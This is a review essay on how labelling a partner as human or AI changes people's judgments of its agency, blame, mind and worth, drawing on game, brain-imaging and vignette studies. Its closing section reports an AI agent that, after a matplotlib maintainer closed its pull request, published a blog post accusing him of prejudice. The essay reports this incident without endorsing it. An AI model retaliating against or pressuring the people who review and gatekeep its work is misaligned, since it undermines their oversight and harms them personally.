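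The students' ratings also only partly matched the label. The Alan group found their partner more cooperative and the game more pleasant but less intuitive. The two groups did not differ significantly in how humanlike they thought the character looked, felt or behaved.

*The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues, October 2025) replaced the "computer" with an "AI". Participants in the online study watched a virtual character look at blocks in a building task and decided whether it was asking for one or merely inspecting them. The character sometimes made eye contact, and sometimes looked at the same block twice. In one half of the study, participants read that its eye movements came from human data, and in the other half, that an AI had generated them.

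The researchers recruited 170 people and analysed 125. The character's behaviour mattered a great deal. Participants gave it a block in 87% of trials with eye contact and 51% without, and in 79% of trials with a repeated look and 59% without. Belief had no significant overall effect (p = .300). There was a three-way interaction between belief, eye contact and repetition (p = .003), which Hechler and colleagues interpret as a greater readiness to see a request in ambiguous behaviour if its source is human. But the differences were tiny:

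| Behaviour | Gave a block, "human" | Gave a block, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated look, no eye contact | 61.4% | 59.9% |
| Eye contact, no repeated look | 77.3% | 76.6% |

Neither difference was significant by itself, and the interaction disappeared when the researchers analysed either half of the study alone. The result is weak evidence that belief changed how people interpreted the gaze.

Hechler and colleagues suggest that people may now see AI systems as closer to humans, or that eye contact prompts them to look for intentions whatever they have read. Their label was also weaker than Caruana's, because participants were given two accounts of where the character's eye movements came from, and neither said that a live person was controlling them. Even so, before each half participants expected the "human" version to communicate better and be more enjoyable to interact with. Their ratings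 afterwards did not differ, but they found the "human" version more natural when they compared the two directly. Those who preferred the "AI" mostly said that it communicated more clearly, although the two versions had behaved identically.

### Opponents in the scanner

Researchers use brain imaging to look for a label effect in the areas people use for mentalising, or working out what someone believes, wants or intends. These areas include the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the temporoparietal junction, behind and above each ear. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby brain cells.

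In a 2002 study by Gallagher and colleagues, recounted by Frith and Singer, people played rock-paper-scissors in a scanner, believing that their opponent was sometimes a person and sometimes a computer. The opponent's moves followed a random sequence in both cases. The medial prefrontal cortex was more active when players thought they were playing a person. Afterwards, they all reported that the two opponents had felt different: the "person" had seemed to be a rational agent with beliefs and desires, while the "computer" had seemed to be working as designed. Players felt more time pressure against the computer, so the person had not simply felt like the tougher opponent.

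In *Are women better mindreaders?*, Krach, Blümel and colleagues (2009) had twelve men and twelve women play the prisoner's dilemma with supposed human and computer partners. A program made random choices for both kinds of partner. If both players cooperated, each got 10 points. If only one defected, the defector got 20 and the other got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything.

The medial prefrontal cortex was again more active for the supposed human. But the mentalising areas were more active with either partner than at rest, and activity in the temporoparietal junction was similar for the two. So even when a brain scan shows a difference between "human" and "computer", people may still be mentalising a good deal about the computer.

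### Separating intention from identity

Players in these early studies knew more about the computer than that it was a machine. Gallagher's team told them that it followed simple rules based on their own last move, and Rilling's team told them that it chose at random. The human opponent, meanwhile, was presumably trying to win. Differences between playing a person and playing a computer could therefore reflect what players believed about how each opponent chose its moves, as well as what they believed it was made of.

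Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, identified this confound and designed an experiment to remove it. They pointed out that Dennett's intentional stance suits any rational agent, human or artificial, and suits neither a pocket calculator nor a human who lacks rationality. Twenty-four students at the University of Birmingham played rock-paper-scissors against four supposed opponents:

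- an active human, described as a professional player
- a passive human, who followed a fixed script of moves
- an active computer, running an invented program called AIRPS that could analyse the player's strategy
- a passive computer, which followed a fixed script of moves

All four opponents were really the same program making random moves. Each student played 50 rounds against each opponent, with a £10 prize for the best overall score. Students won about equally often against all four. In interviews afterwards, none of them doubted the opponents' identities.

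The design has the same four-cell structure as the invented experiment with the porter and the robot. Here the identity effect is the average difference between human and computer opponents, and the intentionality effect is the average difference between active and passive ones. The earlier studies in effect compared an active human with a passive computer, so the difference they measured was the sum of the two effects. A design with all four opponents can measure each effect separately.

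| Comparison | Areas with greater activity |
|---|---|
| Active minus passive | Both temporoparietal junctions, anterior paracingulate cortex, precuneus, right temporal pole, both middle temporal gyri |
| Human minus computer | Right temporoparietal junction, anterior paracingulate cortex |
| Computer minus human | Both frontal poles |
| Active computer and passive human, minus passive computer and active human | Left frontal pole |

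The anterior paracingulate cortex, the part of the medial prefrontal cortex that Gallagher's team had singled out, responded both to human identity and to the belief that an opponent was playing actively. A much wider set of areas also responded to that belief.

To check that these were mentalising areas, the researchers also scanned the same students while they read stories about either a person with a false belief or a photograph that no longer matched the scene. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep track of an outdated representation, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind. The areas that responded more to the false-belief stories overlapped with those that responded to active opponents. The overlap was in both temporoparietal junctions and the paracingulate cortex.

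The analysis found no interaction in these areas, where the active human should have produced an especially strong response if people mentalised only about humans. With only 24 participants, the analysis could have missed a modest interaction, but the result counts against the idea that the mentalising network responds to strategy only in human opponents. Much of the apparent response to a human in the earlier findings may instead have been a response to an opponent with a strategy.

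Whether the opponent was human still made a difference. Abu-Akel and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of a person prompts people to think about mental states, even when that person is following a script and thinking about them doesn't help in the game. They considered whether players were instead simulating the human's hand movements, but players never saw their opponents move, and the brain areas usually linked with such simulation did not respond.

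The result for human identity is less secure. Its two peaks had Z values of 3.32 and 3.43, while those for active opponents ranged from 3.90 to 5.16. The researchers used a threshold of 2.3 for the game and 3.6 for the stories, and neither identity peak would have passed the stricter threshold. They also made the supposed humans fail to respond in 3% of rounds to seem more believable, so the opponents' behaviour differed slightly.

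Even a well-established identity effect might not be a response to substrate, because the word "human" conveys more than what a partner is made of. A person who follows a script has agreed to follow it and could lose concentration or give up, while few people would expect that of a computer. Players may also have thought the professional a better strategist than AIRPS. Still, the four descriptions separate intention from identity far better than the earlier studies did.

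Activity in the frontal poles is harder to interpret. The left frontal pole responded more to the two unusual opponents, the strategic computer and the scripted human. Abu-Akel and colleagues propose that people treat humans as intentional and computers as mechanisms by default, and that the frontal pole helps override this default. They formed this explanation after seeing the result. They acknowledge that at least the frontal poles' stronger response to computers in general may instead reflect players suppressing an urge to copy the opponent's last move.

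A 2012 experiment by Chaminade and colleagues, which Abu-Akel and colleagues discuss, also suggests that how the machine is described matters. Compared with a computer that chose at random, a supposed human opponent produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, both temporoparietal junctions and the right thalamus. Compared with a robot that players believed had artificial intelligence, the supposed human produced more activity only in the temporoparietal junction. Chaminade's team concluded that this area is specifically involved in mentalising about humans. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that the area also responds to active opponents, whether human or machine.

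### From brain activity to seeing an agent

All these studies rely on reverse inference, in which a researcher observes activity in a brain area and infers what the person was thinking. The more often the area is active for other reasons, the weaker the inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area is active in 80% of tasks that involve thinking about minds and in 40% of tasks that don't. If the two kinds of task are equally common, observing activity there raises the probability that the person was thinking about a mind from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%.

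Krach and colleagues note that the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate areas have also been linked with other functions, including uncertainty, cognitive conflict, planning and self-monitoring. Playing rock-paper-scissors against a clever opponent could easily involve all four, because a player has to vary her moves and remember what she has already revealed, which she doesn't need to do against a script. The intentionality effect may therefore include the effort of outwitting an opponent as well as the belief that there is one to outwit. The false-belief stories make mentalising a more likely explanation, but the same area can serve different purposes in different tasks.

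Stronger brain activity is also hard to interpret, because it can reflect either skill or difficulty. Krach and colleagues expected women to be better at taking another's perspective and so to show a stronger medial prefrontal response to the human partner. They found a stronger response in men instead, and considered whether the men were working harder to compensate for weaker mentalising. The men's and women's behaviour in the game did not support that explanation.

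The choice of comparison matters too. *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2026) reports a rock-paper-scissors study in which 46 participants met their supposed opponent, one of the experimenters, and then played against preset moves. Compared with picking out a named shape, the game increased activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and both temporoparietal junctions. In an earlier study of people judging emotions from photographs of eyes, activity in many of the same areas had fallen below the resting baseline. An area can evidently contribute to mentalising whether its signal rises or falls.

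The 2026 study had no computer opponent, so it cannot show a label effect, and Zheltyakova and colleagues accept that playing a game may account for part of the difference. They also found that after winning a round, players repeated the winning gesture only 25.8% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Players may have expected the opponent to notice a successful move and counter it, but people also tend to avoid repetition when they are just trying to be unpredictable. Testing the same game against an active computer and a passive human would help to separate these explanations, because players have reason to hide a pattern only from an opponent that can learn.

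Even a perfect measure of mentalising would not show whom or what the players were thinking about. A student playing against AIRPS might have been thinking about the program's strategy or its programmers' intentions. She might also have found it useful to predict the program's moves as if it wanted to win, even though she was sure it had no desires.

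## Explicit judgments of intention, knowledge and responsibility

Researchers can also ask people whether a machine acted intentionally, what it knew and how much blame it deserves. This lets them separate judgments that a brain scan would combine. Labeling an agent a machine lowers some of these judgments considerably and barely affects others.

### Partners who perform equally well

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 146 studies that compared people's responses to a human partner and to a machine partner that performed the same task equally well. The machines included robots, virtual characters and chatbots, and some studies asked people only to imagine a partner from a written description. One of the 23 responses analysed was agency attribution, which the researchers define as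 crediting the partner with the capacity to start events intentionally and seeing it as the cause of its own decisions or actions. This definition is close to goal-directed choice but adds some independence from outside control.

Because the studies used different rating scales, Zhou and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. This is the average response to the machine minus the average response to the human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses, with a slight correction for small samples. A negative g means the machine scored lower. For example, if ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of −0.7 is a gap of 14 points. For agency attribution, g was −0.705, the largest gap among the 23 responses. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average machine rating is lower than about 76% of human ratings.

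| Response to the partner | g | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency attribution | −0.705 | −1.16 to −0.25 | 11 |
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.648 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Responsibility attribution | −0.511 | −0.72 to −0.30 | 12 |
| Perceived competence | −0.457 | −0.61 to −0.30 | 23 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.086 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.020 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

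Results varied widely across the 11 studies of agency attribution. An estimated 95% of that variation (the I² statistic) came from real differences between the studies rather than from sampling chance. I² doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are, but a rough calculation from the confidence interval, treating the studies as equally informative, puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.66. On that estimate, around one study in seven would find no gap or a gap in the machine's favour.

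The setting explains some of the disagreement. The gap was −1.254 when people met their partner face to face, though this estimate comes from only four studies and its interval is very wide (−2.33 to −0.18). In seven studies where they interacted through a computer, the gap was −0.367 and not significant (−0.79 to 0.05). That second interval includes both no gap and gaps larger than the overall average, so Zhou and colleagues' claim that the gap disappeared in computer-mediated interactions is too strong.

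The figure of −0.705 also should not be read as a label effect, because partners who perform equally well can still behave differently. The researchers required the task, the partner's role and the level of performance to match, but they allowed voice and appearance to differ, since experimenters often use these to make a partner's identity believable. A robot and a student can win the same number of rounds of a game while moving and speaking differently. Someone sitting across a table from the robot sees plastic and motors throughout, while someone typing to it may see only a name on a screen.

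Appearance clearly mattered for some other judgments. People rated machines 0.539 less likeable than humans when they looked different, but only 0.062 less when they looked alike. For competence, the gaps were 0.614 and 0.170. Zhou and colleagues report no robust effect of appearance on agency attribution, but with 11 studies they could easily have missed one, so appearance may account for part of the agency gap, particularly when people meet the machine face to face.

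The machines were also fairly simple. Most ran on fixed rules or older forms of machine learning, or had a hidden person controlling them. None of the generative AI studies the researchers found met their criteria. Some participants who rated a machine low on agency may have been right, and the average may not hold for systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

### Responsibility, strategy and a disappointing game

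People also attributed less responsibility to machines, but the evidence for this comes mostly from imagined encounters. The gap was −0.630 in nine studies where participants only imagined the interaction, and −0.188 in three studies where they interacted in real time, with an interval from −0.59 to 0.21. All the imagined encounters took place online and all the real ones in a laboratory, so the difference could come from either the type of encounter or the setting. Three real-time studies are too few to establish that imagining the encounter widens the gap, but it plausibly could, because a person reading a story has little to go on besides the word "robot", while a person in a laboratory has also watched what the robot did.

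Strategic behaviour hardly differed. Zhou and colleagues use this term for choices in economic games where each player has to anticipate the other's choice. The average gap was −0.086, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. This seems to conflict with Chugunova and Sele (2020), who reviewed more than 110 experiments and concluded that people behave more rationally towards automated agents than towards humans and respond to them less emotionally and socially.

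The two findings are consistent if generosity and anticipation are separate. People were much less prosocial towards machines, for example in dictator games, where one player decides how much money to share and the other has no move to anticipate. A player might share less with a machine than with a person, but plan just as carefully for the machine's next move in a game where it has one. She can plan this way without believing that the machine has intentions.

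Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, studied all these judgments in a single game. They analysed data from 48 Japanese adults in their twenties, who played ten rounds with each of three partners, a woman, a small robot and a computer with a webcam. In each round, both players chose either to take more money or to give way. If only one took, the taker got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both gave way, neither got anything, and if both took, each lost 10 yen. Every partner took six times and gave way four times, in random order, whatever the participant did.

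The researchers falsely told participants that earlier players had earned an average of 500 yen. Someone who always took would have earned 340 yen, and someone who guessed every move correctly only 520. Participants therefore fell short of the supposed average, and it was unclear whether they or their partners had caused this.

On a version of Gray and colleagues' questionnaire, participants gave the robot a higher Agency score than the woman, both before and after the game. The meta-analysis found the opposite on average. The researchers' descriptions probably contributed, because they introduced the woman as another participant but said that the robot used artificial intelligence developed at Osaka University and could make decisions based on the player's facial expressions. Kawai and colleagues also cite evidence that Japanese people tend to attribute more agency to artificial agents.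 Morality was part of the Experience factor in this study, so doubts about a robot's morals would not have lowered its Agency score, whereas they could have in the original survey.

Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much the partner had caused their low earnings. The averages were 4.08 for the woman and 3.42 for each of the machines, and these did not differ significantly. When the researchers subtracted the ratings participants gave themselves, the robot was rated as less of a cause than the woman (p = .005). Responsibility ratings were closer together (3.42 for the woman, 3.02 for the robot and 3.10 for the computer) and did not differ significantly with or without the subtraction.

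Participants who gave the robot higher Agency scores after the game held it less responsible, with a correlation of −0.43. In Gray and colleagues' survey, agency and deserved punishment rose together, but it was clear who had caused the harm. In the money game, nobody knew who was at fault, and Kawai and colleagues suggest that participants doubted such a capable robot could be the cause. A low responsibility rating can therefore accompany a high rating of a machine's agency, so the responsibility gap in the meta-analysis is not indirect evidence for the agency gap.

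### When a human and an AI swap roles

Short written stories, or vignettes, let researchers describe a human and a machine in the same role. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used stories in which hackers steal money from bank accounts. British and American participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each character caused the losses, how far it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that character. Carro and Lagnado use "agency" to mean how much the AI decides for itself, which they varied between stories and did not ask participants to judge.

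In one pair of stories, the instructor asks the executor only to make money, and the executor decides to hack the banks. In the other pair, the instructor tells the executor to hack the banks, and the executor does it. In each pair, a human instructs an AI in one story, and an AI instructs a human in the other. The table gives the average ratings, rounded to whole numbers.

| Who chose the hacking | Character rated | Causality: human, AI | Blame: human, AI | Foreseeability: human, AI |
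|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | Instructor | 51, 27 | 50, 26 | 42, 32 |
| Executor | Executor | 93, 80 | 94, 74 | 81, 69 |
| Instructor | Instructor | 82, 56 | 87, 57 | 81, 65 |
| Instructor | Executor | 84, 62 | 87, 47 | 76, 52 |

When the executor chose the hacking, participants considered the executor more causal and more blameworthy than the instructor, whether the executor was the human or the AI. When the instructor chose the hacking, they considered the human more causal and more blameworthy than the AI, whichever role the human had. They thought the losses in those stories were about as likely without the human as without the AI, so a belief that the human's contribution was more necessary doesn't explain the human's higher causal ratings.

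The label also made a difference in the first pair of stories, where people rated the human higher than the AI in the same role on every measure. Averaging the four causality ratings gives a role effect of about 47 points and a human–AI difference of about 18. When the instructor chose the hacking, the role effect falls to 4 points and the human–AI difference rises to 24. This explains why Carro and Lagnado can report both that judgments depended on the role and that people judged humans more harshly for the same action. The first finding comes from comparing the two characters within a story, and the second from comparing characters with the same role in different stories.

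The comparison between stories is imperfect because Carro and Lagnado collected the ratings for a human instructing an AI in one study and those for an AI instructing a human in a later one, whose participants were on average about seven years older. Participants may also have made different assumptions about how free each executor was. An AI told to rob a bank may seem to have little choice, whereas a person given the same order by an AI can refuse.

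The executors' ratings offer some support for this. The human's blame rating was 40 points higher than the AI's when the executor followed an order to hack, but only 20 points higher when the executor came up with the hacking on its own. The differences in causality and foreseeability also fell by roughly half. Part of the label effect may therefore come from people's guesses about who was really making the decision. But the effect of autonomy seems to level off, because the AI's ratings were no higher in another story where it also set its own goal of gaining power.

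Carro and Lagnado also tested a version of the story that described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the machine chose the hacking, the human user's causality rating fell from 51 with the undivided AI to 25 with the divided one, even though the user gave the same innocent instruction in both versions. The tool was rated 78, close to the undivided AI's 80, and the language model 69. In another version, which added an AI developer, participants rated the developer as highly causal and the user as less so, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The human–AI difference can evidently depend on how a story describes the machine and which other characters it mentions.

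### Blame for polluted groundwater

Carro and Lagnado cite an experiment in Stuart and Kneer's *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) as showing that people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. But Stuart and Kneer concluded in their preprint that participants "did not generally attribute more or less blame" to AI agents than to human or group agents.

Each of 513 Americans read one version of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or an AI-equipped robot that could make its own decisions. The story stated whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. It ended either with many people becoming seriously ill in a dry season, or with heavy rain diluting the fertiliser so that nobody did. Participants rated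 from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater and that he wanted to.

Participants blamed the robot significantly less than the employee or the company in both versions where people fell ill. They also blamed it somewhat less when Jarvis knew about the pollution and nobody fell ill. The difference was significant in every version except the one where Jarvis didn't know and nobody fell ill. The later citation is therefore right about the direction, and the preprint's wording is too strong.

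The difference was small, which the citation does not mention. Whether Jarvis knew affected participants' judgments far more than the type of agent did. Partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.219 for Jarvis's knowledge and 0.038 for the type of agent. The type of agent also had no significant overall effect on how wrong participants considered the action (p = .758).

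Stuart and Kneer report that participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which they call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when someone is harmed, people feel more need to find a human who can take responsibility, so they play down the robot's part. In the preprint they also consider whether people use blame to teach, blaming a robot after a near miss to correct its behaviour but turning to the humans behind it after real harm.

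The experiment did not test these explanations, and the effect itself is uncertain. Participants blamed the robot significantly less after harm only when it knew about the pollution (p = .047), and the difference when it didn't know was not quite significant (p = .078). The evidence is stronger that the outcome affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the other two (p < .001). Studies could therefore find little effect of the label if they described only harmless mistakes, and a much larger effect if they described only disasters.

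Ratings of knowledge and desire did not differ overall among the three agents, but this is weaker evidence of equal treatment than it seems. Half the participants had just read that Jarvis knew about the pollution and half that he didn't, so their knowledge ratings mostly show that they accepted the story. People who watched a robot spread fertiliser might not conclude that it knew anything. Average desire ratings were below the midpoint in every version, so participants didn't think that any of the agents particularly wanted to pollute the groundwater. This left little room for the robot to score lower.

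The label may have affected judgments of knowledge in one condition. When Jarvis knew and people fell ill, participants rated the robot's knowledge lower than the employee's (p = .027), although both stories stated the knowledge in the same words. When nobody fell ill, the ratings did not differ significantly (p = .910). Perhaps participants who were reluctant to blame the robot became reluctant to say that it knew. But the overall analysis found no significant interaction between agent and outcome for knowledge, so the difference may be due to chance.

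Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people mean such words literally. They asked participants how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" in quotation marks, that he had information about it and that he was aware of it. If people spoke of a robot's knowledge only figuratively, they should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" for the robot. But the wording made no more difference for the robot than for the employee or the company (p = .390).

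Stuart and Kneer take this to mean that people were unwilling to fall back on a metaphor. But participants rated each statement separately instead of choosing between them. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so participants could agree with both statements whatever they thought about robot minds. The result counts against an obvious reluctance to say that a robot knows things, but it doesn't show what participants understood "knows" to mean.

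The preprint's questionnaire also asked whether Jarvis polluted the groundwater intentionally. The main text gives no results for that question, although it is the one that comes closest to measuring agency.

### Explaining an act and judging a mind

Researchers can also study how people understand a machine by looking at how they explain its behaviour. Stuart and Kneer describe a 2019 study in which de Graaf and Malle presented behaviours that were equally surprising, intentional and desirable whether a robot or a human performed them. Participants used the same kinds of explanation for both, referring to what the agent believed and wanted, but they mentioned needs and wants less often for the robot. In the hospital floor plan example, people might say that the porter took the lift because he wanted to deliver the samples in time, and that the robot took it because it knew the fire door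 was shut.

Both explanations treat the detour as something the carrier did for a reason. But de Graaf and Malle matched the behaviours for how intentional they were, so their result concerns how people explain intentional acts. It doesn't show that people are as likely to see an act as intentional when a robot performs it as when a person does. The rarer mention of wants is still interesting, because a goal-seeker needs something like a desire as well as information about the world.

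Two other findings from Stuart and Kneer's review suggest that the answer depends on how general the question is. On standard tests of mental-state attribution, Banks found that people attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved the same way, as long as cues such as gaze and voice also matched. But when she asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. Bigman and Gray found that people thought artificial agents were less able than a committee of humans to plan their actions and think things through.

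The label therefore seems to lower judgments of what a machine can do in general more than judgments of what it knew or meant on a particular occasion. Kneer also found that people were as willing to attribute deceptive intentions to a robot as to a human. However, the comparison between general and particular judgments draws on studies that used different machines and questions, and the general questions more often left people to imagine the machine's abilities for themselves.

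Labeling an agent a machine can raise or lower the blame it receives, so blame follows neither pattern. In dilemmas where an agent could sacrifice one person to save several, Malle and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for failing to act, but blamed humans more for acting. Hong found that people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents. When Hong and Williams described a parole decision based on racist assumptions, people blamed the human and the AI equally. A study that measured only blame would therefore be a poor guide to whether people deny that machines have agency.

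A researcher could use the hospital floor plan to separate general judgments from particular ones. Viewers would see the same dot labelled either as a porter or as a robot, and rate both whether it took the lift to deliver the samples and whether it was the sort of thing that can act intentionally at all. If the machine label lowered only the second rating, viewers would be interpreting the robot's behaviour much as they did the porter's, despite having a lower opinion of robots in general. If it lowered both ratings equally, that opinion would be affecting how they understood the detour itself.

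## Valuing machines less and excluding them by rule

Someone watching the dot on the hospital floor plan may agree that the robot took the lift to deliver the samples, and still care much less about damage to the robot than about an injury to the porter. She may also expect the robot to do a worse job, or support a rule that keeps robots out of the lift during visiting hours. She can have any of these reactions without denying that the robot acts on purpose, though they are easily mistaken for such a denial. Some people's reasons for them, however, depend on what they think a machine can do.

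### The worth of a digital copy

In *Substratism*, Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) studied substratism, the tendency to value AIs less because they are not biological. A substratist can accept that an AI thinks and still value it less because it runs on silicon.

The researchers developed a questionnaire to measure this attitude in five preregistered studies with 2,129 participants, reducing a large pool of statements to eight. Answers to the eight statements correlated well enough for a single score to summarise them, and this held in two new samples. Scores correlated with how threatening people found AI and how much they interacted with it. They also predicted whether people put humans and animals before AIs in moral dilemmas and charity donations, and whether they chose to learn about an AI rights charity and its petition.

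Substratism had little or no correlation with other prejudices or with their underlying causes. This is unusual, because people who hold one prejudice often hold others. For example, people who prefer a society in which some groups dominate others tend to score higher on both racism and speciesism, the moral devaluation of animals because of their species. The weak correlations could mean that substratism is a prejudice with its own causes, or that many high scorers aren't prejudiced and just doubt that there is anything in a machine to protect.

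According to *Substratism, Societal Collapse, & The Origin of Continents*, a newsletter issue by the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, participants imagined that a human or a pig had been copied onto a computer, and that the copy thought, remembered and felt pleasure and pain just as the original did. When they could protect only one side, she reports, they chose one biological human over roughly 1,000 digital ones, and they made the same choice for pigs. The paper's abstract mentions moral dilemmas but gives no ratio, so the figure is second-hand.

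Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show why people valued the copies so little. Suppose a participant thinks there is a probability *p* that a digital human feels anything, and values one that does feel at *v*, where a biological human is worth 1. The expected worth of each copy is *p* × *v*, so she is indifferent between one human and *N* = 1/(*p* × *v*) copies. A participant who is certain that the copies feel (*p* = 1) but values each at a thousandth of a human (*v* = 0.001) arrives at 1,000. So does one who would value a feeling copy as much as a human (*v* = 1) but sees only one chance in a thousand that it feels (*p* = 0.001). Only the first is a substratist, because the second values the copies less solely out of doubt that they feel. The description of the copies should have removed that doubt, but people don't always believe the premises of a thought experiment.

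Neither of these participants needs to doubt that the copies can plan and choose. In the survey by Gray and colleagues, reluctance to harm a character was much more closely related to its perceived capacity for experience than to its perceived agency. Similarly, people who save one pig instead of 1,000 digital pigs are unlikely to be doing so because of the pig's ability to plan. The word "substratism" has also been associated with feeling. In *Word: substratism*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) reports finding "anti-substratism" in a 2017 announcement of a talk called "Can machines feel?"

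For an earlier paper, *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) surveyed 300 Americans about their personalities, social attitudes, feelings about AI and views of technology. The strongest predictors of moral consideration for AIs were substratism, identifying as a science fiction fan, positive emotions towards AIs, and techno-animism, the belief that technological objects have something like a soul or life force.

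It is not very surprising that substratism was a strong predictor, since a measure of bias against AIs is bound to overlap with a measure of moral concern for them. Pauketat and Anthis also counted the perception of mind as part of moral consideration, alongside outcomes such as support for AI rights and charitable donations. Their overall result therefore cannot distinguish people who think machines have no minds from people who think machine minds don't matter.

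Another of their findings shows that beliefs about capacities matter too. Participants attributed more emotional capacity to future AIs than to current ones, and valued them more as feeling entities. Most people presumably expect future AIs to run on computer hardware too, so if a non-biological substrate were all that lowered a machine's worth, participants would have valued current and future AIs equally. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. People were less prosocial towards machine partners, but they may have thought that a machine has no use for money or kindness.

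### Rating a machine's advice

People may also rate a machine's work lower because they know a machine produced it. To test this, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* varied the labels on texts independently of their true source. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg took the texts from an earlier project in which people and GPT-4 advised a friend facing a possible break-up. They used only texts written under instructions to sound human, and kept the 50 from each source that earlier readers had found most humanlike. This made false labels easier to believe, but it also means the texts were not typical of either source.

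Each participant saw only one kind of label and rated five texts from 1 to 5 on four statements. The statement about overall quality was that the reader would be satisfied with the advice. The others concerned three kinds of empathy:

- cognitive: the author seems to detect the friend's emotional state
- emotional: the author seems to experience similar emotions or situations
- motivational: the author seems motivated to engage empathetically with the friend

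The first experiment analysed ratings from 641 people. The table leaves out a third group, who saw no label.

| Average rating | Human text, human label | Human text, AI label | AI text, human label | AI text, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.64 | 3.52 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.58 | 3.54 | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.46 | 3.31 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.96 | 3.86 | 4.32 | 4.13 |

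The AI label lowered the average rating slightly in all eight comparisons, but none of the four label effects was significant at the researchers' threshold (p < .01). The actual source mattered more than the label, and participants rated the AI's texts significantly higher on every measure except emotional empathy, where the difference was not significant. Even with truthful labels, the AI's advice scored higher for quality than the human advice (3.91 to 3.64), so any bias against the AI label would not have stopped readers from preferring the AI's work.

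The researchers excluded almost a third of the original participants because they could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. They then ran a second experiment with more prominent labels and 500 people in the final analysis. This time the AI label significantly lowered ratings of overall quality, from 3.91 to 3.60, and emotional empathy, from 3.41 to 3.08. Texts written by the AI again scored higher than those written by humans on overall quality, cognitive empathy and motivational empathy.

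The researchers conclude that readers respond mainly to the language of the advice and that evidence of a bias against AI labels is limited. This is a fair summary for quality, where the source made a difference of 0.59 points and the label 0.31. But their strict significance threshold may understate the label's importance. In the second experiment, the label's effects on cognitive empathy (p = .04) and motivational empathy (p = .012) would have been significant at the more common threshold of .05. For emotional empathy, the label had a significant effect and the source did not.

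It makes sense that the label had its clearest effect there. Readers can find signs in a text that its author understood the friend's situation, but no wording proves that the author has felt the same way. They have to judge that from what they know about the author, and many people believe that a machine feels nothing. Like the low value people put on digital copies, this effect concerns experience more than agency.

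The statement about motivation comes closest to agency, because someone who is motivated to help has a goal. In the first experiment, AI texts labelled as AI averaged 4.13 on this statement, while human texts labelled as human averaged 3.96. Readers were willing to say a machine author seemed motivated. They were only judging how the author seemed, so they may not have thought the machine really had a motive, but their answers aren't a denial of agency. A low rating for quality wouldn't be one either, since a porter who always delivers the samples late is still an agent.

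Earlier studies found a stronger bias, perhaps because the participants had more at stake. The paper describes a 2025 study by Rubin and colleagues in which people shared an emotional experience of their own and received a reply. They found the reply less empathic if they believed an AI had written it, and were willing to wait much longer for a human reply when an AI could have answered at once. People who wait for a human may care that somebody took the time to listen. They can want this and still fully accept that the AI chose its words to comfort them.

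### A task reserved for people

A rule can exclude a machine before anyone judges its work. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers maintain it and review proposed changes. On 10 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in places where the swap was safe. Longterm Wiki's copy of the proposal, *PR #31132*, cites earlier tests in which the replacement took 24% less time in one case and 36% less in another.

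The account belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer and use the internet with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the proposal. PC Gamer reported in *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* that the task was open only to human contributors.

The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and discrimination and claiming that he felt threatened by a machine that could do his work. Willison (2026), a programmer, quotes the agent's message to Shambaugh: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

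The agent was in effect asking for its code to be judged blind. It was right in saying that Shambaugh had not rejected the code for being bad, and that the same change from a human beginner would probably have received a review. The label clearly affected the decision, but this doesn't show that Shambaugh thought the agent incapable of acting, or that he had no good reason to treat it differently.

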